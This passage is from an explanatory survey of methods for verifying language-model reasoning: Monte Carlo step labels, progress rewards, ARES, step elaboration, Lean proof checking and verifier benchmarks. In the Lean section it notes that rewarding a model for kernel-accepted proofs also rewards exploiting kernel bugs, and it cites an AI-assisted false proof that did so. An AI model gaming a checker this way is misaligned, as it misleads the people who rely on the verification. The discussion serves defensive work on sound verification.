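Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the computation needed for this labelling with OmegaPRM, a method that looks for the first error by binary search. The completer continues a flawed solution eight times from its midpoint. If any continuation reaches the correct answer, the method treats the first half as correct and searches the second. If they all fail, it searches the first half. A solution in 16 pieces then needs about four rounds of sampling instead of 16. By also reusing old continuations,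 the method produced 75 times as many labels for the same computation.

The search assumes that the completer never recovers from an error and never fails after correct steps. If the error is in piece 3 and the completer recovers from it at piece 8, the search moves to the second half and treats piece 3 as correct. The researchers acknowledge that their labels contain both kinds of error. To reduce these labeling errors, they left out questions that were very easy or very hard for the model.

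OmegaPRM also cuts solutions by length, so a "step" can end mid-sentence. Half a sentence may not make a claim, in which case it is neither valid nor invalid. It still gets a label, because a completer can continue from it and succeed or fail.

### What later work found

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who develop the Qwen models at Alibaba, reached a similar view of these labels after disappointing results with their own PRMs. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, they argue that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, whereas a value model predicts future success. Training a PRM on Monte Carlo labels mixes these two tasks.

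To test the labels, they labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by Monte Carlo sampling and once by asking a large language model to judge each step. They trained one PRM on each set of labels and a third on the human labels in PRM800K. The PRM trained on human labels was best at finding the first wrong step in a solution, and the one trained on Monte Carlo labels was worst. The order reversed when the PRMs had to pick a solution with the right answer out of eight. We would expect this if Monte Carlo labels measure the chance of success, but the differences on the second task were only about one percentage point, and all three PRMs did worse than a simple majority vote.

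Their results on fully correct solutions are stronger evidence. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels accepted only 54% of correct solutions, while the PRM trained on labels from the language model accepted 95%. On grade-school problems, the figures were 91% and 99%. This pattern is expected if Monte Carlo labels penalise valid steps for being hard to continue from. However, a PRM trained on the published Math-Shepherd labels had the opposite fault, accepting 95% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but locating the error in only 4% of the flawed ones.

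Researchers disagree about whether soft or hard labels are better. Wang, Li and colleagues found no substantial difference. In a small test by Luo and colleagues, a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference at first, but hard labels were much better after they kept only the solutions where the sampling and the language model agreed on where the first error was. They think soft labels hurt the PRM's training by giving perfectly correct steps scores below 1. They also tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, and results got worse as the threshold rose. They recommend that developers who have to use these labels count a step as wrong only if every continuation fails.

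Monte Carlo scores also need to be combined differently to score a whole solution. Suppose the chance of success rises from 0.5 to 1 over a two-step solution, and through 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 over a four-step one. Both solutions are certain to be right by the end, but the products of their step scores are 0.5 and 0.24. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2024) found that the product consistently performed poorly with scores of this kind because it favours short solutions. Zhang and colleagues got better results from the last step's score alone. The solution has given its answer by then, so the PRM is acting as an outcome reward model. Zhang and colleagues also examined four published PRMs, in which the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions.

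Monte Carlo labels remained in use after these findings. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) repeats *Math-Shepherd*'s assumption, describing the method as defining a step's true label as the probability of reaching the correct answer from it. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains a PRM directly on soft labels. *SCAN* (2025) treats the errors in Monte Carlo labels as noise and tries to remove it. Some of the error is sampling noise, because eight samples are few. But a step's validity would still differ from its chance of success even if that chance were known exactly.

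Another response is to measure both validity and the chance of success. Chen and colleagues trained a model with a separate output for each, using a language model as judge to label whether steps were correct. In their tests, an ordinary PRM was better at detecting errors early in a solution, and a value model was better at detecting them late. This makes sense because a late error leaves little time to recover, so it is more likely to ruin the answer. The chance of success is also useful for guiding a search, because it helps a solver choose among several valid next steps.

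### Rewarding progress

Instead of labelling a step with the chance of success after it, developers can use the *change* in that chance:

progress = (chance of success after the step) − (chance of success before it)

Progress labels correct the ranking in the earlier example. If the completer was certain to succeed before the slip, the slip lowers its chance of success from 1 to 7/8 and gets a negative label. The trigonometric step gets a positive label if it raises the chance from 1/1,000 to 1/8. Progress labels do not penalise valid steps merely because the problem is hard.

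Labels based on the change in the completer's chance of reaching the correct answer still don't measure validity. A routine valid step gets a label near zero because the completer would have taken it anyway. Multiplying both sides of an equation by zero is valid but may get a negative label. A miracle step, which jumps to the correct answer without justification, may raise the chance from nearly 0 to 1, the most progress a step can make.

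Progress labels are also harder to estimate. With eight continuations, the standard error of each estimated chance can be as high as 0.18. The standard error of the difference between two independent estimates can reach 0.25, twice the drop caused by the slip.

Adding up the progress over a whole solution cancels the intermediate chances of success and leaves the final chance minus the initial one. All solutions to a problem that end in the right answer therefore have the same total, whether or not their steps are valid. Progress labels divide the credit for the outcome among the steps. Feng and colleagues use a ratio instead of a difference. Their method works on many partial solutions at once and keeps or drops each according to a weight, the square root of the ratio of its current chance of success to its previous one. Multiplying these weights along a solution again cancels everything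 except the correctness of the final answer.

Zheng and colleagues describe another version of the idea, ProgRM, which ties the reward to how much of the task is complete. (The later section on learning theory covers a theorem about rewards based on changes in value.)

### Is an answer correct exactly when every step is?

Feng and colleagues observed that earlier papers had never formally defined a correct step, and they proposed two axioms:

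1. If every step of a solution is correct, its answer is correct.
2. If any step of a solution is incorrect, its answer is incorrect.

Together, these imply that an answer is correct exactly when every step is correct. The paper concludes that a step is correct if the model has any chance of reaching the right answer from the solution so far, and incorrect otherwise. The first half of this conclusion follows from the second axiom, because a solution with the right answer cannot contain an incorrect step. The second half also requires the model to always have some chance of finishing correctly after correct steps, an assumption the proof does not state.

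A step is correct in this sense exactly when it would get a hard Monte Carlo label of 1 with unlimited samples. If the axioms were true, hard labels would measure correctness, and every labeling error would come from using too few samples.

The first axiom is true if "correct" means sound. The induction proof in the section on valid arguments shows that sound steps lead to a conclusion that follows from the given facts, so the answer is right if the last step answers the question. The axiom is false if "correct" means only valid, because a solver who starts from the false equation 5x = 6x − 7 can reason validly to the wrong answer, x = 7.

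False positives refute the second axiom. In the solution with two sign errors, the mistakes cancel and the answer is 14. Zhang and colleagues counted 521 solutions with right answers and wrong steps in ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which humans have marked the first error. When they had people read solutions with correct answers from one of their own models, flawed ones were more common on harder problems. The axiom therefore fails more often on the problems where developers most need help judging steps.

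Feng and colleagues wanted to select right answers, and the second axiom may be a tolerable simplification for that purpose. Judging derivations requires a weaker version: if the conclusion rests on an unsound step, the solution has not established its answer, even if the answer is right. This version is true, but it can't be used to produce labels automatically, because an answer key can show that 14 is right but not whether the solution established it.

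## How can a check follow the logic of a chain?

A check follows the logic of a chain if it tests whether each claim follows from what the chain has already established. Monte Carlo labels don't test this, because they record only how often a solver succeeds after a step. Three methods come closer. ARES, the loosest, asks a language model how well the surviving earlier claims support the next one. Step elaboration makes a model write out the missing detail of each step and account for everything the step uses. A formal proof checker such as Lean is the strictest.

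All three avoid asking a model for a single verdict on a whole chain. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, showed that this works badly. They gave ChatGPT 50 valid chains and 50 flawed ones for grade-school problems and asked whether the reasoning was correct. It passed 98% of the valid chains but caught only 4% of the flawed ones, so it was right about half the time. Models have improved greatly since then, but the researchers' remedy is still used. They had the model number the facts in the question and cite, for each step, the smallest set of earlier lines that it used. A separate call to the model then judged each step from the cited lines alone, and a chain passed only if every step did.

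This procedure tests validity, so a step that follows from an earlier mistake passes. The chain still fails, because the mistake itself fails. But someone who wants to know which claims in the chain to believe needs a test of soundness.

### Three kinds of unsound step

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARES with a bad solution to the running example, in which the fraction x/(3x − 7) equals 2/5. The solution goes wrong in three consecutive lines.

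| Line | What is wrong | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 | The problem says 2/5. | Ungrounded |
| 5x = 9x − 20 | 3 × 7 is 21, not 20. | Invalid |
| x = 5 | It follows from the line above, which is wrong. | Propagated |

The first section defined invalid steps and propagated errors. An ungrounded step is one that misstates the given facts. A judge who reads the three lines together can easily accept the last one, because its algebra is right.

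ARES needs an entailment model, which takes a set of premises and a claim and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how probable it is that the premises entail the claim. In the experiments this was usually a language model with a suitable prompt. Suppose a chain starts from given facts C₁ to Cₙ and derives m further claims. You and colleagues call the chain *hard-sound* if the entailment model E gives every derived claim a score of 1 when all the earlier claims are its premises:

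E(C₁, …, Cₙ; Cₙ₊₁) = 1, and so on up to E(C₁, …, Cₙ₊ₘ₋₁; Cₙ₊ₘ) = 1

If the entailment model makes no mistakes, hard soundness is the classical condition, and the induction proof in the section on valid arguments shows that the conclusion follows from the given facts. But a single score of 0.99 breaks hard soundness, and the definition gives no way to assess the claims after it.

### How ARES scores a chain

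ARES deals with doubtful claims by sometimes keeping them as premises and sometimes leaving them out.

1. Start a set of premises by including each given fact with the probability p that it is right, which is normally 1 or close to it.
2. Ask the entailment model how probable it is that the current set entails the next claim, and record the score.
3. Add the claim to the set with a probability equal to its score. Otherwise leave it out.
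4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the end of the chain.
5. Run the whole procedure N times and average the scores of each claim.

Each average estimates a quantity called the claim's entailment stability, τ. To calculate τ exactly, we would take every combination of kept and dropped claims, multiply its probability by the score that the next claim gets from it, and add up the results. For the given facts, let αᵢ be 1 if fact i is in the set and 0 if it isn't. The probability of a combination is then the product, over all the facts, of

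pᵢ^αᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − αᵢ)

The paper prints the second exponent as αᵢ, which is a misprint. Each derived claim multiplies the probability by its score if the run keeps it, and by 1 minus its score if the run drops it. (The printed equation gives only the first of these cases.)

This example uses invented scores for the three bad lines above, labeled A, B and C, and treats the given facts as certain. The entailment model mostly detects that A miscopies the fraction, and gives it 0.3. It gives B a score of 0.2 if A is in the set and 0 if it isn't, so the stability of B is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The score of C depends on which of A and B the run kept.

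| Lines kept | Probability | Score of C | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| A only | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.024 |
| Neither | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The stability of C is 0.084. A judge who used all the earlier lines as premises would have scored the three lines 0.3, 0.2 and 1, and so passed the propagated error with the maximum score.

This works only if the entailment model departs somewhat from classical logic. Line A contradicts the given facts, and in classical logic contradictory premises entail every claim, so a model that followed classical logic perfectly would give any later line a score of 1 in every run that kept A. Language models score entailment more as people do, based on whether there is a connection between the premises and the claim.

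Sound chains also lose marks if the entailment model scores their valid steps below 1. Suppose each claim needs the one before it, and scores 0.9 when that claim is present and 0 when it is absent. The scores then fall from 0.9 to 0.81 to 0.729, by the same multiplication as in the section on approximately valid steps, and the tenth claim gets 0.35. You et al. chose the pass mark for each test by trying different values on labelled examples.

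A mistake that the conclusion doesn't use lowers a product of step scores, but it need not lower the stability of the conclusion. However, the algorithm has no rule for temporary assumptions. A proof by contradiction might start with "Suppose N is the largest even number." This doesn't follow from anything before it, so a strict entailment model would give it a low score, and most runs would drop it, leaving the proof without its starting point.

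### What the guarantee covers

You and colleagues prove that a modest number of runs is enough. If

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, all m averages are within ε of the true stabilities. For a chain with 10 derived claims, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is ln(400)/0.02, or about 300 runs.

The proof starts with Hoeffding's inequality, which says that the average of N independent numbers between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the m averages is off by that much is at most m times that bound. Setting 2me^(−2Nε²) equal to δ and solving for N gives the formula. Long chains therefore need few extra runs (N is about 530 for 1,000 claims), but halving ε quadruples N. The program does less computation than this because it can reuse a score whenever the same premises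 and claim come up again.

The paper's abstract describes this as a statistical guarantee of soundness, which is too strong. The theorem limits the error from sampling, but τ is defined by the entailment model's scores. If the model gives 5x = 9x − 20 a score of 1 whenever it sees the previous line, every run that kept that line will keep this one too, and more runs will only make the estimate of the wrong number more precise. You and colleagues acknowledge that ARES depends on the quality of the entailment model. Their model chose among seven labels, which they converted to numbers, from "very likely" (1.0) and "likely" (0.8) down to "very unlikely" (0), but nothing ensures that 80% of the steps it calls likely are valid.

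They compared ARES with several other methods, including a plain judge, where the same language model scores every step of the chain in one go. The table gives macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and weights recognising sound steps and recognising unsound ones equally. Each cell gives the figure for ARES first, then the one for the plain judge.

| Test set | With GPT-4o-mini | With Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
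| ClaimTrees (artificial logic) | 0.903 / 0.628 | 0.723 / 0.502 |
| CaptainCookRecipes (cooking steps) | 0.633 / 0.530 | 0.517 / 0.366 |
| DeltaBench (long chains of thought) | 0.708 / 0.381 | 0.498 / 0.494 |
| PRMBench (mathematical solutions) | 0.640 / 0.643 | 0.636 / 0.675 |

ARES did best on ClaimTrees, which the researchers built to contain propagated errors. Each chain applies made-up rules such as "from AZ, derive DG", but one rule it uses is missing from the given list, so every claim from that point on is unsound. In one chain, the plain judge caught the use of the missing rule but gave full marks to the next claim, which applied a listed rule to a symbol the chain had never properly derived. ARES gave that claim 0. With GPT-4o-mini, ARES still scored at least 0.89 on chains of 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4.

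On PRMBench, the plain judge did as well as ARES or better. The paper's text reports the best result for ARES with GPT-4o-mini, but its table shows the judge slightly ahead. On DeltaBench, a simpler method that scores claims one at a time but keeps all the earlier ones as premises got 0.699 with GPT-4o-mini, almost as much as ARES. Most of the improvement over the plain judge therefore came from scoring the claims separately, and very little from dropping the doubtful ones. You et al. explain that naturally occurring chains contain few propagated errors, and that annotators don't always mark them. ARES is worth the extra computation mainly when errors spread a long way and the user wants to find every claim they affect.

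### Writing out what a step leaves unsaid

ARES checks each claim as written, so it can't find a mistake hidden inside one. In research mathematics, a single sentence can leave out a page of argument. A mathematician who doubts such a sentence usually tries to write out the missing argument. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) turns this habit into a procedure for an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

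The agent splits a proof into steps and expands each one into a more detailed derivation of the same claim. It also sorts everything the derivation uses into three groups:

- *Local context* consists of statements from the proof itself that are still in force. An assumption made for one case, for example, drops out when that case ends.
- *Outside knowledge* consists of substantial results from elsewhere. The agent must write down exactly what it is using, give a proof or a precise reference, and explain why the result applies.
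- *Background theory* consists of routine logic and algebra that no reader would question.

The step is valid if the claim follows from the local context and the outside knowledge, using the background theory. Sun illustrates this with the usual proof that √2 is irrational. If √2 = a/b, then a² is even, so a is even too, because only even integers have even squares. The local context for this last step is that a² is even and the unstated fact that a is an integer. The outside knowledge is the fact about even squares. The background theory is a single use of modus ponens. A later step substitutes a = 2k into 2b² = a² and needs no outside knowledge. The agent can stop explaining when it reaches the background theory, whereas Lewis Carroll's Tortoise never let Achilles stop.

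Every step begins as *open*. It becomes *verified* when the derivation is complete and every outside result has support. It becomes *flawed* only if the agent finds a definite error, such as a false statement, an invalid inference or a theorem whose conditions don't hold. The agent must then re-examine the supposed flaw and return the step to open if the objection was only about wording or an unstated convention. A step that the agent merely fails to justify stays open. The agent accepts a proof when every step is verified, and rejects it after confirming a flaw or going five rounds in a row without progress.

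The agent is not allowed to verify a step by replacing the proof's reasoning with a better argument for the same claim. For example, one solver inferred that a denominator was 35 because it was a multiple of 5. A capable model could easily prove from the equation that the denominator is 35, so without this rule the check would pass the solver's invalid step.

Sun tested the method on 21 AI-written proofs of problems from First Proof, a set of research-level mathematics questions. Experts had established that 11 of the proofs were sound and 10 were not. A method got credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if it also identified a faulty step. The figures are averages over three runs.

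| Method | Sound proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof in one prompt | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Agent told to read the whole proof strictly | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Agent working sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Agent elaborating each step | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Elaboration did no better overall than going sentence by sentence and asking for ordinary comments. It accepted no flawed proofs, while the simpler method accepted one, but it rejected one more sound proof than the simpler method did. With so few proofs, this is weak evidence that sorting the ingredients of each step helps. The evidence that going step by step helps is somewhat stronger.

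The flawed proof that all the other methods missed relied on a general rule about coverings, which wrap one space several times around another. The rule is true for finite structures, but the proof applied it to an infinite one. A model that reads the whole text finds a theorem that looks correct, followed by a correct calculation. Having to name the theorem and check its conditions exposes the error.

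The three sound proofs that the agent rejected all depended on conventions that specialists don't write down. One concerned subgroups of certain Lie groups, which are continuous groups of symmetries. Specialists in that area assume these groups are groups of matrices, but the general definition allows others, and the proof fails for those. The other two divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix that the problem described as positive semidefinite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, although the ones people use in practice don't. The agent verified the Lie group proof after Sun supplied the missing assumption and a reference solution.

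It is debatable whether these rejections were mistakes. Each proof, like the inference that Peter is Greg's cousin, becomes valid once we add a premise that its intended readers already accept. A referee from the field would fill in the premise without noticing, but a student would be right to ask about it.

Other results from the same study are reasons for caution. In ten further runs on a shortened version of the proof about coverings, the agent accepted the proof once. When it rejected the proof, it argued that the bad claim contradicted the local context. The claim did, but this was a proof by contradiction, in which the author is trying to reach a contradiction. The verifier had therefore reached a correct verdict through an invalid step. Sun also found that another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged all 21 proofs correctly when the prompt just asked it to find flaws or gaps. He suspects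 that it had seen public discussion of the problems during training. It is also possible that a well-worded prompt to a strong model works as well as the elaborate procedure, and we can't tell from this test which explanation is right.

### How a formal checker meets the classical condition

Checking a proof in Lean requires no judgement. A finished Lean proof is a complete derivation in which every inference applies one of a small number of fixed rules. According to Lean's reference manual, a minimal program called the kernel does nothing but check such derivations. People and models rarely write these derivations by hand. Instead, they use *tactics*, which are commands such as "simplify" or "solve these linear equations" that search for a derivation and send it to the kernel. If a faulty tactic produces an invalid derivation, the kernel rejects it.

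The kernel removes the difficulties described in the section on valid arguments. It enforces the rules about temporary assumptions, cases and arbitrary numbers, and it rejects circular proofs. Errors in abandoned attempts don't affect the check, because they aren't part of the derivation it receives.

A user can still leave a gap in a proof on purpose. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, and it lets users add their own axioms, including false ones. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore tells readers to have Lean list the axioms behind a theorem and check that only the three standard ones appear.

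We still have to trust Lean's rules and the program that applies them. The rules are about as safe as ordinary mathematics. Earlier work showed that they are consistent if and only if standard set theory remains consistent when infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", a kind of very large infinite number, are added. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) also prove that Lean and this extended set theory have the same theorems in second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

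The program is more vulnerable. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. It contained no placeholders, and the kernel accepted it, but it was not a proof. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted on Tildes by the user skybrian, quotes the developers' explanation that the disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. They released a fix an hour after receiving a report. According to the release note (Lean, 2026), the bug let a malicious program get the kernel to accept any theorem. A separately written kernel, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Kumar had found a different one in it. Running proofs through several independent kernels makes accepting a false one much less likely, because it has to get past all of them.

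An honest mathematician would hardly ever run into a bug like this by chance, but rewarding a model for every proof the kernel accepts also rewards it for finding one. Lean's manual accordingly distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit the system, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. For these it recommends a tool called Comparator. Someone first writes a trusted file containing only the statement of the theorem. According to Reservoir, the directory of Lean packages, Comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation and confirms that its statement and definitions match the trusted file. It then checks the axioms and runs the proof through the kernel again.

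### Translating a chain into formal steps

Lean can check only Lean code, so somebody has to translate an informal chain into Lean first. Until recently, translation took too much work for most purposes. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that AI now makes it possible for mathematicians to verify their own papers in Lean.

However, if the translator finds its own proof, Lean establishes that the conclusion is true, but not that the original steps are valid. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning experiment in which the model had to write a complete Lean proof of the same result after each chain of thought. On two sets of logic problems, it earned the reward only 13.77% and 4.35% of the time. The proofs that passed were typically a single automatic command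 that had little in common with the model's steps. The accuracy of the answers and the soundness of the reasoning were both lower than with a reward for answers alone.

Other systems translate one step at a time. In *Safe* (2025), a language model decides whether a step is doubtful enough to need checking and, if so, writes a Lean theorem that would support it. The step passes if a prover can prove the theorem. *HERMES* (2025) uses three verdicts: correct, incorrect, and "verification failure" for steps that Lean could not settle. The third verdict is necessary because a failed proof attempt may mean that the step is wrong, the prover is too weak, or the translation is bad.

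The translator also has to decide what to use as premises. The leap to 35, for example, could be translated as "if x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, then 3x − 7 = 35", which is true and which a prover would quickly confirm. It could also be translated as "if 3x − 7 is a multiple of 5, then 3x − 7 = 35", which is false. Only the second translation tests the inference that the solver made. A check that gives the prover everything known so far tests only whether a claim is true in its context, not whether the solver's stated reason supports it.

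A different trade-off is to use a simpler formal language. Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, translate solutions into a notation close to ordinary mathematics that labels each line as a fact, an assumption, a definition, a theorem or a conclusion. A language model then checks each conclusion against the few lines it depends on (almost never more than four), with help from an algebra program and an automatic logic solver. They report that over 90% of statements survived both translation and checking. On competition problems, the system judged 92% to 96% of solutions correctly, compared with 2% to 7% for translation into Coq, an older proof checker similar to Lean, because most Coq translations failed. However, 79% to 90% of the solutions had the right answer, so a judge who accepted everything might have scored nearly as well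 as the system. The final verdict also comes from a language model, so this method lacks the certainty that makes formal checking attractive.

Two systems from 2026 try to make formal steps match informal ones. *FaithSieve* (2026) addresses the fact that a single written step often contains several operations, such as a substitution, a new fact and a change of goal. It has a language model write out what is known and what remains to be proved before and after each operation, and checks each transition separately. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to produce training data for a model that checks proofs in ordinary language. Every Lean step must come with an explanation of exactly what it does, and the instructions forbid covering several informal claims with one automatic command. If Lean rejects the proof because the mathematics is false, unjustified or incomplete, the first failing step shows where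 the reasoning went wrong. Unlike Monte Carlo labels, these labels depend on whether a step follows, but they are reliable only if each explanation matches its Lean step, which the kernel cannot check.

### Does the formal statement mean what the author meant?

Even a perfect kernel can't tell whether a theorem in Lean is the theorem that somebody wanted. The running example shows how easily the two can differ. A correct Lean statement is

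```
theorem numerator (x : ℚ) (h : x / (3 * x - 7) = 2 / 5) : x = 14
```

where ℚ stands for the rational numbers. Since numerators are whole numbers, a translator might reasonably write ℕ, the natural numbers, instead. But Lean rounds division down in ℕ, so 2/5 becomes 0. The hypothesis then holds for x = 10 as well, because 10/23 also rounds down to 0, and the theorem is false.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives a similar example. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because ℕ in Lean includes 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, although it would reject any attempted proof.

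A mistake that makes a formal statement false usually comes to light, because nobody can prove the statement. A mistake that makes it weaker than intended is more dangerous, because a valid proof then seems to establish more than it does. The Lean community warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis". Readers can also overestimate what has been proved when the code contains no mistake. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code"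 could easily be misled.

How hard it is to check a statement depends on the definitions behind it. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Running the check took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Nobody needs to read the code to trust the result, because the theorem can be stated in one line and Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, contains a statement of it that experts have checked. Mathlib also has a checked statement of the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the hypothesis, found with Claude. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that more than 175,000 modules passed formal checks, including those by two independent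 verifiers.

The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is much harder to check in this respect. The company Axiom has a formal proof, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports no known claim that anyone has checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since an error in one would probably have made the theorem false. This evidence is reasonable but inductive, and it concerns the one part of the argument that the kernel doesn't cover.

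Claude's solution of the invariant subspace problem in December 2026 shows how someone can examine a statement more directly. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. The proof takes five pages, and Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, reports that it passed machine checking.

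An independent site, Go Check Yourself, then examined both the proof and the statement. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the auditors ran the proof through three separately written kernels and found that it relied only on the three standard axioms. They also expanded every definition in the formal statement and found that it was about Hilbert space. This mattered because mathematicians had already found such operators in the 1980s on Banach spaces, which are more general, so a proof about those spaces would not have been new.

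The auditors then deleted the word "closed" from the statement, and Lean correctly rejected the proof. The theorem is false without that word because, for any nonzero vector v and operator T, the finite linear combinations of v, Tv, T²v and so on form a subspace that T maps into itself and that is too small to be the whole space.

Two preprints from 2023 had claimed to prove the opposite of Claude's theorem. Each must contain an unsound step, but the formal proof of the theorem doesn't show where.

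## How well do verifiers find the invalid step?

On competition-level proofs, the best language-model verifiers find about 80% of the wrong steps and accept about 95% of the correct ones. Many other verifiers accept nearly every step. These figures depend on the task and on how graders treat steps that build on an earlier mistake.

### Three tasks and two scores

A benchmark for verifiers is a set of solutions in which people have already marked the mistakes. It can support three tasks:

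- judge every step
- judge the whole solution, which passes only if every step does
- find the first wrong step, or report that there is none.

Suppose the solver in the running example forgets to double the 7 at step 5, and a verifier flags only step 4. The verifier correctly rejects the whole solution, but for the wrong reason. It fails to find the first error, and it misjudges both steps by rejecting the valid step 4 and accepting the invalid step 5. Judging whole solutions is therefore the most forgiving of the three tasks.

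A score has to reflect both kinds of mistake. Let a be the share of correct items that the verifier accepts, and r the share of wrong items that it rejects. Then

- balanced accuracy = (a + r)/2
- balanced F1 = 2ar/(a + r), the harmonic mean, which stays low if either share is low.

A verifier that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 50% and a balanced F1 of 0. In the first-error task, a flawed solution counts toward r only if the verifier picks the first wrong step.

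*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the first-error task on 3,400 solutions that 12 models wrote for problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiads. Each label required agreement from three experts, and the researchers added up to two more if the first three differed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the experts could not agree, so the most debatable cases are missing. Even among the flawed solutions they kept from the hardest problem set, the first three experts had agreed on only 48%. Among solutions with right answers, the share that contained an error rose from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest set.

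PRMBench (2025) has labels for every step. According to *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model inserted PRMBench's errors into correct solutions, so they may not resemble the mistakes that models make naturally.

### Does a valid step from a false line count as wrong?

The line x = 7 is false, but it follows validly from the mistake at step 5. A teacher who allows "error carried forward" gives credit for that line, while a strict grader marks it wrong.

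Zheng and colleagues avoided the question by ignoring everything after the first error. Pandit and colleagues chose strict grading, because a contestant in an olympiad gets full marks only if the entire solution is correct. Their instructions to annotators give the example of a solver who writes 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. Both steps count as wrong. (ARES follows the same convention.)

A verifier's score can depend heavily on whether the benchmark counts a step as wrong when it follows validly from an earlier mistake. Hard2Verify contains 780 wrong steps in 158 flawed solutions, an average of nearly five each. If each flawed solution had just one original mistake and its other wrong steps followed validly from it, a verifier that judged validity perfectly would accept every correct step but reject only 158 of the 780 wrong ones, or 20%. Its balanced F1 would be 34%, lower than many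 mediocre models score.

Language models get a prompt that explains the strict rule, so a capable model can follow it. A PRM only outputs scores, and its training labels may have followed a different rule. The first-error task is a fairer test of PRMs because the two rules agree up to the first mistake.

### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce released Hard2Verify in October 2025. They took 80 problems from recent contests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions. The final set has 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. More than three-quarters of the solutions are to open-ended problems, where a verifier can't succeed just by knowing the answer.

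Fifty-two annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, spent over 500 hours on the labels. They could consult the official solutions. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. Annotators accepted a step that cited a theorem only if the theorem's conditions held, and they accepted "case 2 is similar" only if the same argument really did apply to that case.

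The annotators accepted 58% of the steps. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

The researchers then tested 29 verifiers. This table gives results for six of them, in per cent.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Balanced F1, every step | Balanced F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
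| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 2.5 |

The verifiers differ much more in how many wrong steps they reject than in how many correct steps they accept. The weak ones accept almost every step. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two polynomials were identical after showing only that they were equal at one point. A verifier from ByteDance accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

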